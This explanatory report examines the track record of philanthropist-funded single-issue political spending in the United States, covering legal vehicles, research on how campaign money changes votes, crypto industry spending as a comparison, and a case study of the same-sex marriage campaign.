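# The track record of philanthropist-funded single-issue political spending

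## What single-issue political spending is and how to judge it

Single-issue political spending is money that people or organisations put into elections, ballot measures or lobbying to advance one cause, rather than a party or a business interest. In the United States, some of the largest sums have come from very rich donors who began as philanthropists. Over the past two decades, these donors have paid for campaigns on same-sex marriage, climate change, gun safety, criminal justice, election rules, pandemic preparedness and, most recently, the safety of artificial intelligence. The results have varied widely. Explaining why takes care, because the easiest figures to collect, dollars spent and races won, are poor measures of what the money changed.

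### Cause money, party money and industry money

A single-issue donor wants a particular position to gain support, whoever holds the seat, while a party megadonor wants one party to hold more seats. An Astral Codex Ten blog post on technology money in politics argues that party groups support whichever candidates their party nominates and don't push them towards positions voters wouldn't already like. A rough test of whether a donor is single-issue is whether they would back a candidate from the other party who agreed about the cause, though for some causes hardly any such candidates exist.

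Industry money often passes that test, but it differs from philanthropic money in who gains. The best-known recent example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political committee. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) lists its chief backers as the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All three stand to earn more if Congress writes friendly rules, whereas a philanthropist who funds a campaign for a gun law earns nothing from it. A company can also weigh its political budget against expected profits and keep spending every two years. The crypto industry has spent roughly half a billion dollars over two election cycles. Industry and philanthropic money can overlap, as when some of the AI safety money in 2026 came from an AI company. But both kinds of donor use much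 the same methods, which makes Fairshake a useful comparison.

Charitable donors go into politics mostly because a law can affect more people than a grant. A donor who pays lawyers for people facing long sentences could instead fund a campaign to have the legislature shorten those sentences. Politics is also cheaper than most people assume. Astral Codex Ten puts all spending on the 2018 American elections at about $5 billion, in a year when Americans spent $12 billion on almonds. At that scale, one billionaire can become the country's largest spender on a chosen issue.

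### What each legal vehicle allows

American law sets different limits, tax treatment and disclosure rules for each political spending vehicle, so a donor can't simply use a charitable foundation to influence an election.

| Vehicle | Permitted political work | Cap on gifts | Deductible? | Public disclosure of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited lobbying, including on ballot measures; nothing for or against candidates | None | Yes | No |
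| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Almost no lobbying; nothing for or against candidates | None | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofit | Unlimited lobbying; some election work | None | Generally no | Usually no |
| Super PAC | Unlimited independent spending on elections; no gifts to candidates | None | No | Yes, though the original source may stay hidden |
| Hard money (gifts to a candidate's campaign) | Anything the campaign needs | $3,500 per election | No | Yes, above a small threshold |
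| Ballot committee | Campaigning for or against a ballot measure | None | No | Yes, under state rules that vary |

501(c)(3) charities, the organisations philanthropists know best, face the tightest rules. The 501(c) labels come from the section of the tax code that exempts nonprofits. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report from Congress's research service, explains that these charities may not take any part in a candidate's campaign, and that lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of their activities. Ballot measures count as lobbying because the tax rules treat a popular vote on a law as legislation. Most public charities can opt for a numerical test, which lets them spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million.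 A charity reaches that ceiling at a budget of $17 million. One that spends $100 million a year can put only 1% of it into lobbying before it must pay a 25% tax on the excess.

Private foundations, through which billionaires usually give, face stricter rules on lobbying. They generally pay a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure, and a further 100% if they fail to correct it in time. They can still fund nonpartisan research and discussion of broad social questions.

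Donors who want laws passed tend to set up or fund a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit and may do election work as long as that isn't its primary activity. The Internal Revenue Service decides case by case what counts as primary, and Congress has barred it from spending money on clearer rules. Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4). Since 2026 the federal deduction has saved a top-bracket donor at most 35 cents on the dollar, so a $1 million gift to a 501(c)(3) charity costs about $650,000 after tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full million. Many groups run both kinds of organisation. The gun-control organisation that Michael Bloomberg founded has a 501(c)(4) action fund and a 501(c)(3) support fund, according to Ballotpedia's *Everytown for Gun Safety*.

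Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections and a follow-up case opened the way to committees that take unlimited gifts. They make independent expenditures, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) defines in *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* as spending that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate, without any cooperation with a candidate or party. Super PACs must report their donors, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the original source of the money isn't always disclosed. A super PAC can list a 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its own donors. Maine has tried to cap gifts to super PACs, and a federal appeals court heard arguments about the cap in July 2026 (Miller,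 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*).

Hard money, which donors give directly to candidates, is scarcer than outside money because federal law limits it. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) sets the limit at $3,500 per person per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election together. Candidates prefer hard money because they decide how to spend it. One billionaire can therefore contribute little of it, but a thousand donors who each give a candidate the maximum provide $7 million. By contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that limits on contributions to ballot committees violate the First Amendment, so one person may pay for nearly all of a ballot campaign.

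### Five routes from money to a result

The most familiar route is electing allies, which works only if the money changes who wins, the winner acts on the cause once in office, and that one vote matters. Primaries look more promising than general elections because voters can't use party labels to choose between the candidates. Molly White, a software engineer and writer who tracks the technology industry's political money, found some support for this in the 2026 crypto results. She counted $48.5 million in spending by crypto committees on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026).

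Political spending can deter politicians it never targets. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million on attack ads against Katie Porter, a crypto critic running in California's Senate primary, and she came third. Astral Codex Ten concedes that she might have lost anyway, but the conventional wisdom was that the crypto industry had successfully warned everyone else in Congress. An earlier paper, *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013), models an interest group that bases its gifts on what both candidates in a race have promised it. The group can then threaten to fund a politician's rival, and if the politician gives way, it doesn't have to spend the money. That would help explain why interests with billions at stake spend so little in public. It also means that a group can lose influence without any change in its budget, once politicians stop believing the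 threat. Fairshake took credit when the crypto sceptic Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, but he won two years later even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning.

Ballot measures bypass legislators. About half the states let citizens put a proposed law or constitutional amendment to a popular vote, and the campaign writes the text. If the measure passes, that text becomes law, whereas helping a candidate win only puts a sympathetic person in office. There is no federal equivalent, so each victory covers one state, and courts or a hostile legislature may still undo it.

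Funders can also try to change public opinion. This is slow, and it is very hard to trace a shift in opinion to a particular grant. It still suits philanthropists, because discussing a broad social issue doesn't count as lobbying if it avoids specific legislation, and charities and foundations can pay for it with tax-deductible money. When it works, every other route costs less.

Single-issue spending also funds organisations that lobby. Bloomberg planned to put $50 million into Everytown when it launched in 2014. By 2024, on Ballotpedia's figures, it was spending $2.3 million a year on federal lobbying, had announced a $45 million election programme and was running its own litigation arm. Such organisations keep working between elections, when legislators draft bills and agencies write rules. How much they achieve is a matter of opinion. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford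 Social Innovation Review that judging advocacy is a craft rather than a science, because campaigns can suddenly succeed after appearing to fail, or stall when they seem to be going well.

### Salience, coalition breadth and spending strategy

Three conditions might explain why some efforts succeed and others fail. All three are vague, so rating a case as low, middling or high on each requires definitions.

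Issue salience is how much an issue affects voters' decisions, as distinct from which side of it they favour. Most people may support a policy without ever casting a vote because of it. A good sign of high salience is that candidates raise the issue in their own ads without anyone paying them to. Crypto had low salience in 2024, when the ads against Porter didn't mention it. When salience is low, politicians can go along with a donor at little risk with voters, but they also gain no votes by doing so. Salience can change, however. Lang and Price report that some progressive candidates in the 2026 Democratic primaries successfully attacked opponents over their crypto ties, making the money itself a campaign issue.

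Coalition breadth is how far a cause's support among politicians, organisations and donors extends across parties and kinds of interest. Counting endorsements can overstate it. Fairshake backed 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats for the House in 2026, but according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), its network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. A better measure is whether people who disagree about most other things support the cause when it needs votes.

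Spending strategy covers the choice of target (candidates, ballot measures, lobbying, persuasion, organisations), place, timing and message. Of the three conditions, it is the one donors control most and the easiest to misjudge in hindsight. A fair rating depends on what the donor could have known at the time, because judging by the result would make every losing strategy a bad one.

### Four steps of success, and the counterfactual

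Success comes in steps, and most publicity stops at the lowest:

1. The cause's side wins a race.
2. A law passes.
3. Officials enforce the law.
4. The law is still standing years later, after new elections, lawsuits and attempts at repeal.

A ballot measure starts at step two. When the spending is meant to win an office with its own powers, such as a local prosecutor's, the new official's policy takes the place of the law. The crypto industry's experience shows that winning elections doesn't guarantee all the laws a funder wants. The industry helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers in 2024, and they later helped pass a law on stablecoins (tokens backed by dollars). But in September 2026 the Senate voted against advancing the Clarity Act, the wider crypto bill the industry wanted, because Democrats opposed it.

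Even when a law reaches step four, the donor's money may have made no difference. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. For a single race, this is *p₁ − p₀*, where *p₁* is the chance of winning with the money and *p₀* is the chance without it. A win rate reflects only *p₁*. Suppose one donor spends on ten safe seats and raises each candidate's chance of winning from 97% to 98%. The expected number of wins is 9.8, and the money accounts for 0.1 of them. A second donor spends on ten close races and raises each chance from 45% to 50%. The expected number of wins is 5, and the money accounts for 0.5 of them. The second donor has about half the expected win rate but five times the impact.

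Fairshake's 2026 record is a real example of this. After the election, a spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White split the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidate won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost, because it spent the most on competitive races. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which small sums for near-certain winners reward loyalty and raise the overall win rate. The strategy wasn't new. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning.

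The 92% figure provides almost no evidence that the money wins elections, but that doesn't mean the money spent on safe seats is wasted. Chamon and Kaplan predict that special interests will give mainly to lopsided winners because they want the officeholder's support, not to change who wins the seat. If so, the test of the spending is how those members later vote.

The record of ten wins in 18 races is also hard to interpret. White's competitive group includes some underdogs, so ten wins could be better than expected. But 2026 was a wave election, in which a national swing helped Democrats win in places they seldom do. The network had spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats, so it was going to lose some races whatever its ads did. To work out how many of the 18 races the money decided, we would have to estimate how they would have gone without it, and the best evidence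 for that comes from experiments on campaign effects.

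## What research finds about the effects of political money

Political scientists have two good ways to estimate what a campaign's money changed. They can run a field experiment, in which a campaign contacts a random sample of voters or precincts and leaves the rest alone, and compare how the two groups vote. Where they can't randomise, as with most television advertising, they can compare neighbouring places that got different numbers of ads. Simply comparing spending with results can overstate the effect of money when donors back likely winners, and understate it when campaigns in trouble spend the most.

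Most of this research covers general elections between a Democrat and a Republican, where campaigns persuade the fewest people. Voters seem easier to persuade in primaries and on ballot measures, where they can't rely on party labels.

### General elections

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine studies of their own with Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the labour movement. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate is zero. The earlier experiments imply that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

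Bad canvassing doesn't explain this. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the same organisation's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly 2 points. Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already learned whatever they care to know about the candidates, and most rely on party. They estimate that canvassers in 2016 would have gained more votes by getting existing supporters to the polls than by trying to change minds.

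Campaigns can persuade people months before an election, but the effect doesn't last. Television ads for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points many months before the election, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, one organisation's canvassing raised support by about 6 points in late August. The effect had disappeared by election day, and the same canvass had no effect when the organisation repeated it in the autumn. A donor who pays for summer ads and polls straight afterwards will therefore get an encouraging result that is a poor guide to the November vote.

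One of the few exceptions is a single-issue campaign. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who called themselves pro-choice. Many of them hadn't realised that the Republican incumbent didn't consistently share their view. The mail corrected that belief and changed some of their votes. But the group had unusual advantages. The senator disagreed with much of his state on an issue that voters understood and cared about, and the group had a list of its own supporters, which most campaigns can't build because most voters don't answer surveys.

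Working America found persuadable voters by running experiments early and then concentrating on the kinds of people who had responded. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) put the gain over targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition at 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. But the evidence that the improved targeting worked comes from non-randomised comparisons, and the researchers warn that the exceptions they found could be flukes.

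Few of the pooled experiments tested television or online ads, which is where most large donors' money goes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 real campaign ads in 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed 34,000 people either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked for their views. The campaign ads moved opinion of the targeted candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale. They moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Ads from outside groups had about the same effect as the candidates' own, and attack ads about the same as positive ones. A later *Errata* corrects eight errors in the paper without changing its conclusions. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online ads outside surveys, randomising them by precinct.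 More than 1.1 million impressions had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, report more encouraging results for donors, at least in races below the presidency. They matched the number of ads aired in the last two months of each campaign with county results in more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Their stricter test compares adjacent counties in the same state but different television markets. These counties tend to be alike, but their residents see different numbers of ads because stations sell airtime by market.

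| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-airing advantage | Cost per added vote, 2016 prices |
|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 points | $365 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | $125 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 points | not estimated |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | not estimated |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | not estimated |

Ads work better for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In the surveys that Sides and colleagues used, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20% to 40% couldn't rate House or Senate candidates. Ads seem to gain votes by persuading people rather than changing which party's supporters turn out.

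These figures conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero than they seem to. A Senate candidate needs an advantage of roughly 2,000 airings to gain a single point. Most field experiments measure the effect of one more contact and are too small to detect effects of that size. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many tiny effects could add up over a whole campaign. Even so, going from an extreme disadvantage in airings to an extreme advantage (three standard deviations either side of the average) raises a Senate candidate's share by about 1 point. That is enough to decide only close races, and the two sides usually match each other's advertising.

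Recent research has mainly revised estimates of how much better a campaign could do with the same budget. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every relevant test that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, a total of 146 experiments on 617 ads with more than 500,000 respondents. Including every test matters because campaigns and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. The average ad moved voting intention, measured straight after viewing, by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

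Ads were commonly 50% more or less effective than those averages, and hardly any feature of an ad reliably predicted how well it would do. Particular tones, messengers, emotional appeals and uses of facts worked in some elections and not in others. Campaigns therefore do better to test their ads than to trust a consultant's rules. Hewitt and colleagues start from the $200-a-vote figure and simulate a Senate campaign with $5 million for advertising. It gains 25,000 votes without testing and about 40,000 with testing, at around $125 each. For a campaign with $1 million, testing lowers the cost only to about $150 a vote, because the cost of testing is spread over fewer airings. All this assumes that differences between ads in a survey carry over proportionally to votes on election day, which nobody has properly tested. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

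### Primaries

Many single-issue donors prefer primaries because they lack party labels and tend to have little-known candidates and few voters. These donors are more confident than the evidence warrants. Kalla and Broockman found only seven usable estimates from primaries. The average effect was 4.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. In Philadelphia, the 11-point effect was still about 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but by then the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

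Sides and colleagues left primary ads out of their data, so their cost figures don't apply to primaries. Primary voters are probably easier to persuade than general-election voters, but how much easier is still a guess, and any precise cost per vote for a primary is an extrapolation.

### What an added vote costs

For mail or canvassing, the cost of one added vote is *c / (t × e)*, where *c* is the cost of contacting one person, *t* is the chance that the person votes, and *e* is the share of contacted voters whom the contact persuades.

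In a hypothetical House primary, 60,000 people vote. A group sends several mailings to 80,000 registered voters at $4 a person, and half of them turn out. If the mail persuades 1.5% of those 40,000 voters, the group gains 600 votes for $320,000, or about $533 each. The 1.5% figure is close to the most precise mail estimate in Kalla and Broockman's primary data (1.4 points) and well below their average.

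In a Senate general election with 3 million voters, the group might have a budget of $2 million. If it spends the money on the same mail, each added vote costs $4,000 if 80% of recipients vote and the mail persuades one in 800 of those voters. For television ads, Sides and colleagues estimate a cost of $200 a vote. The $4 price, the turnout rates and the sizes of the two electorates are illustrative assumptions.

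| | House primary, mail | Senate race, mail | Senate race, television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $320,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Votes added | 600 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Gain in vote share | 1 point | 0.02 points | 0.33 points |
| Cost per added vote | $533 | $4,000 | $200 |

On these numbers, a vote won with television ads in the Senate race costs less than half as much as a vote in the primary. But money spent to change who wins still goes further in the primary, because so few votes can change the result. One point of vote share costs $320,000 in the primary and $6 million in the Senate race.

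How much the money changes a candidate's chance of winning also depends on how uncertain the race is. Suppose both races are toss-ups and every added vote comes from the main opponent, so that it counts twice in the margin. Suppose the final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points in the primary, where polls are poor, and 5 points in the Senate race. Then $320,000 raises the primary candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, while $2 million of television ads raises the Senate candidate's from 50% to about 55%. To compare the two, a donor also has to decide how much more a Senate seat is worth than a House seat.

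The primary figure depends heavily on how many voters the mail persuades. The cost per added vote falls to $178 if the mail persuades 4.5% of voters and rises to $1,600 if it persuades 0.5%. The television figure is probably too low for a super PAC today. Inflation since 2016 would raise $200 to roughly $275, and federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election. The calculation also leaves out any response from the other side. If a rival's donors match the money, neither group gains an advantage from its spending.

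### Ballot measures

For years, the standard view was that spending could defeat a ballot measure but not pass one. Its best-known source is Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), which draws on surveys of interest groups and the finance records of 168 ballot campaigns in eight states. Gerber found that business groups were good at blocking other people's proposals, but their spending seldom got unwilling voters to pass new laws. Citizen groups with broad support were much better at passing laws.

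In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser argued that simple comparisons make spending in favour of a ballot measure look wasted because supporters spend more when they expect to lose. They studied California measures from 1976 to 2004 using instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in spending unrelated to a measure's existing popularity. After that correction, they found that spending in favour of a citizen initiative substantially raised its chances of passing, just as spending against it lowered them.

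An experiment later supported them. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, studied a political committee's statewide mail programme in Oregon in 2008, which was randomised by precinct and involved around 18% of the state's households. The mail changed how people voted, both for and against initiatives, with no sign that it worked through turnout or through getting people to finish their ballots. Two initiatives would apparently have passed if the committee hadn't campaigned against them. Kalla and Broockman's data include twelve estimates from this experiment. Ten are between 1.6 and 2.8 points, and the other two are near zero.

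The average effect across all the ballot-measure experiments is 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0, which makes it more certain than the result for primaries. But it depends heavily on one mail programme in Oregon, which produced more than half of the 23 estimates. An effect of 2 or 3 points can make a losing measure pass only if it was already close.

A billionaire with a cause doesn't clearly fit any of Gerber's groups, having a company's money and a citizen group's aims, but perhaps not a citizen group's members. If citizen groups win because their proposals are already popular, a donor can do the same by choosing a popular proposal. But if they win because they have volunteers and local credibility, money won't easily replace either.

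### Lobbying

Researchers can't randomly assign lobbyists to bills, so the evidence on lobbying is weaker. The most thorough study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington, interviewed people on the different sides, and followed each issue for up to four years. Policy didn't change on most of the issues, and the side with more money was hardly more likely to get its way.

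Lobbying money can matter even when its effect is hard to measure. Existing policy reflects earlier fights, many of which the richer side won, so well-funded groups may spend heavily just to keep what they have. Rich interests also often line up on both sides of an issue, or alongside poorer allies, which makes any link between money and success harder to see. The study does show that the odds strongly favour the status quo, which puts most philanthropists at a disadvantage because they want to change a law, but helps any who only want to block one.

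How much voters care about an issue also affects who wins. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters weren't paying attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise and informal groups with strong business representation did much of the drafting. Once the public began to care, politicians had a reason to defy managers.

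Culpepper's cases are about business, but they imply a tradeoff for a cause donor who opposes an industry. Keeping the issue out of public view lets the donor's experts influence the details, but industry is strongest under those conditions. Publicizing the issue weakens the industry's advantage but also brings in voters and party leaders whom the donor can't control.

### Deterrence, agendas and organisations

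None of these methods can detect deterrence. An experiment compares voters who got a message with voters who didn't, whereas deterrent spending is meant to influence politicians in other races. Researchers can't set aside a comparison group of legislators, since all of them read the same news about a colleague who lost. At best, they can look at where a threat would be credible. Kalla and Broockman suggest that interest groups may find it easier to threaten officeholders with spending in primaries than in general elections. If so, spending that moved few votes could still make other politicians more cautious, but showing this would take evidence about how those politicians behaved.

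Agenda-setting is just as hard to detect. Kalla and Broockman deliberately left out the effects of changing a candidate's positions or what the media cover. A donor's biggest success might be to get both candidates to adopt the same policy before the campaign starts. The issue would then not affect anyone's choice between them, and a study of persuasion would find no effect.

The research doesn't capture slow organisation-building because the studies are too short. Most of the experiments cover a few weeks, and Baumgartner's team stopped after four years. Working America had developed its canvassing scripts over several election cycles before Kalla and Broockman measured the effect of a single conversation, so the experiments show what its canvassers achieved at the door but not what it took to build the operation. Public opinion can change even more slowly. Kalla and Broockman cite Americans'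 acceptance of gay and lesbian equality, and suggest that such gradual changes come from sustained advocacy combined with younger generations replacing older ones.

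## The campaign for same-sex marriage

No American state issued marriage licences to same-sex couples at the start of 2004, but by the end of June 2015 every state had to. People who write about philanthropy often describe the campaign as one of its greatest successes, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) paid the historian Benjamin Soskis to check that claim. His report, *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (2018), draws on the main books, press articles and evaluations, but he interviewed nobody for it. Many of those sources came from people who had run or funded the campaign and had reason to credit their own plans for its success.

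### A court victory without large donors

In 1990 Hawaii refused marriage licences to three same-sex couples. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, a gay-rights legal organisation, both declined the couples' request to take their case. A local lawyer took it at half the normal rate, and the couples raised the money from small donors nearby. In 1993 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the refusal was sex discrimination unless Hawaii could show a compelling reason for it.

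At the time, the Hawaii case did the cause more legal harm than good. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. By 2000, thirty states had passed laws against recognising them. Hawaii's voters ended the case in 1998 by giving the legislature the power to limit marriage to opposite-sex couples. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), only 27% of Americans favoured legal same-sex marriage in 1996.

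The ruling did settle an argument among activists over whether to pursue marriage. Many had thought it unwinnable, or a patriarchal institution that gay people should reject. Once a state's highest court had taken the claim seriously and opponents had begun passing laws against same-sex marriage, the larger organisations could hardly ignore the issue.

### Freedom to Marry and the 2004 bans

Evan Wolfson, a lawyer at Lambda Legal who had helped with the Hawaii case behind the scenes, wanted an organisation that worked only on marriage. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a San Francisco foundation, offered $10 million if other donors would match it. When they wouldn't, the fund instead gave $2.5 million in 2001, which Wolfson used to start Freedom to Marry. In an account on the Haas Jr. Fund's website, Wolfson recalls that many gay-rights leaders thought the project misguided.

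The failure to find matching money is good evidence that the Haas grant made a difference, since no other foundation was ready to take its place. Soskis thinks Wolfson might have started the organisation without the grant, but that it would have been much less effective. Even with the grant, its annual revenue stayed between $1.2 million and $1.5 million until 2009, and about three-quarters of the $60 million it eventually raised came in after 2010.

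In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that same-sex couples could marry there. Opponents tried to amend the state constitution, as they had in Hawaii, but this time a local coalition called MassEquality had the money to fight them. Its campaign cost about $700,000, and its donors included Tim Gill, who had made a fortune from the publishing software company Quark. The coalition lobbied legislators, helped re-elect supporters and defeated a few opponents, and the amendment failed.

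Elsewhere the backlash was worse than in the 1990s. San Francisco's mayor began marrying couples in defiance of state law, President George W. Bush endorsed a federal constitutional ban, and Bush's adviser Karl Rove urged Republicans to put state bans on the ballot to bring conservatives to the polls. In November 2004 eleven states voted on bans, and all eleven passed them, with an average of 70% in favour. Some gay-rights groups wanted to give up on marriage.

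### The roadmap and the charitable money

The main funders wanted to continue. According to Bridgespan's *Marriage Equality*, a case study by a consulting firm for nonprofits, the Gill Foundation and the Haas Fund brought 26 movement leaders together in early 2005 to agree on a strategy. By June a working group had a plan, drafted mainly by Matt Coles of the ACLU. Its name, "10-10-10-20", came from its targets for the 50 states:

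- marriage in ten states;
- civil unions in ten more;
- some lesser recognition, such as domestic partnerships, in another ten;
- a real shift in public opinion and organising capacity in the other twenty.

The campaign planned to begin in the courts of states where voters would find it hardest to overturn a ruling, and to work through friendly legislatures. It would go to Congress or the Supreme Court only after enough states had changed their laws. The planners feared a repeat of 1986, when the Supreme Court upheld laws against gay sex and took 17 years to reverse itself. Gun-safety groups later copied the state-by-state approach.

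Participants disagree about whether activists or funders first pushed for a common plan. Soskis finds little sign that the organisations would have agreed on a formal plan without pressure from the funders. It is less clear how much the plan mattered, because the campaign soon departed from it. People who had never signed up to it brought some of the most important lawsuits, and the national victory came sooner than the planners expected.

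The plan guided the first of three main streams of money, the charitable grants of the Civil Marriage Collaborative, which eleven funders had set up in 2004 and which eventually had 14 partners. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018) puts the pooled fund at over $20 million and the partners' total giving, including their separate grants, at more than $153 million. The pooled money went to 501(c)(3) organisations, so it paid mostly for polling, canvassing, advertising and work with churches, and for very little lobbying.

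In its first year the Collaborative gave $935,000 to 17 organisations in ten states. After 2010 it halved the number of states it funded and asked applicants for polls showing that they could win. It also learned to work around the legal limits on charities. Where a ballot measure was likely, its grantees spent a year or more on public education, then wound down as the election approached and 501(c)(4) groups took over. Donors could therefore deduct gifts for the early persuasion, but not for the final campaign. Freedom to Marry raised about 80% of its money for charitable work and 20% for politics.

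### Proposition 8 and the change of message

In May 2008 California's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban, and about 18,000 same-sex couples married over the next few months. In November the state's voters chose Barack Obama for president by a wide margin, but they also passed Proposition 8, a constitutional amendment that limited marriage to a man and a woman, with 52% of the vote.

Opponents of Proposition 8 raised over $44 million but lost to supporters who raised over $39 million, nearly half of it from the Mormon Church and its members. Early polls had made the measure look weak, and the opponents trailed in fundraising until they made a late emergency appeal. A year later, voters in Maine overturned a same-sex marriage law that their legislature had passed.

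After these defeats, funders paid for much closer study of what the campaigns had been telling voters. Some of this research had begun earlier. In a study for the Gill Foundation, 57% of respondents thought gay Americans didn't share their basic values, and from 2006 the Collaborative's funders had paid for focus groups, long interviews and trial advertisements in California. In one trial, a week of ads meant to create empathy with gay couples raised support for same-sex marriage by 11 points in one county, while support in a comparison county stayed flat. The first county later became the only one in Southern California to reject Proposition 8. These results are encouraging, but they compare only two counties, and other experiments show that gains from political ads can disappear within days.

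Thalia Zepatos of Freedom to Marry and the pollster Lisa Grove reviewed more than 85 data sets from earlier state campaigns, and activists tested new messages in Oregon. They concluded that the campaigns had relied too much on rights and benefits. Straight voters thought of their own marriages in terms of love and commitment, so a list of legal benefits gave them little reason to think gay couples wanted the same thing. The new ads focused on love and commitment instead. They often featured a parent or other relative describing how they had come to support same-sex marriage, which probably made it easier for undecided voters to do so too.

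Message researchers wrote in *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon* (HuffPost) that they gave state campaigns all their material, including drafts and interview transcripts, so that each campaign could adapt the message and find local speakers. Freedom to Marry grew from five staff to 40 and added a 501(c)(4) arm, and its revenue rose from $2.5 million in 2010 to $12.2 million in 2014.

Soskis calls the message research perhaps the donors' strongest claim to influence. But a national tracking poll had already found a majority for same-sex marriage in August 2010, before most voters could have heard the new message. Hewitt and colleagues later tested hundreds of campaign ads and found few types of message that reliably did better than others, which is another reason for caution. Changing the message from rights to love may well have helped, but the campaigns that did so also had more money,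 started earlier and faced a friendlier public than the losing campaigns before them.

### Tim Gill and New York's Republican donors

The second stream of money went into state legislative races. After the 2004 bans, Gill set up the Gill Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) whose strategists chose candidates to support or defeat and shared their choices with a network of other donors. Legislative races are cheap, so modest sums can matter. In one race that Joshua Green described in the Atlantic in 2007, donors around the country sent cheques of up to $1,000 to the opponent of Danny Carroll, a Republican leader in Iowa's House. Carroll lost, and he didn't know about the donors until Green called him.

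In 2006, 50 of the 70 candidates Gill Action targeted lost, and Democrats took control of at least one legislative chamber from Republicans in four of the 13 states where it spent money. Like Fairshake's win rate, this is weak evidence of impact, because 2006 was a wave election for Democrats. But control of a chamber could matter a great deal to the cause. After Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, Democratic leaders in the legislature blocked an amendment to overturn the ruling by refusing to allow a vote on it.

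Gill spent $1 million in 2008 helping Democrats win the New York State Senate, but a marriage bill failed there in December 2009 by 38 votes to 24, with eight Democrats voting against it. Gill then helped fund Fight Back New York, which campaigned against senators who had voted no. Three of them, including two Democrats, lost their seats. Senators who were unsure how to vote next time now knew that they might lose theirs if they voted no.

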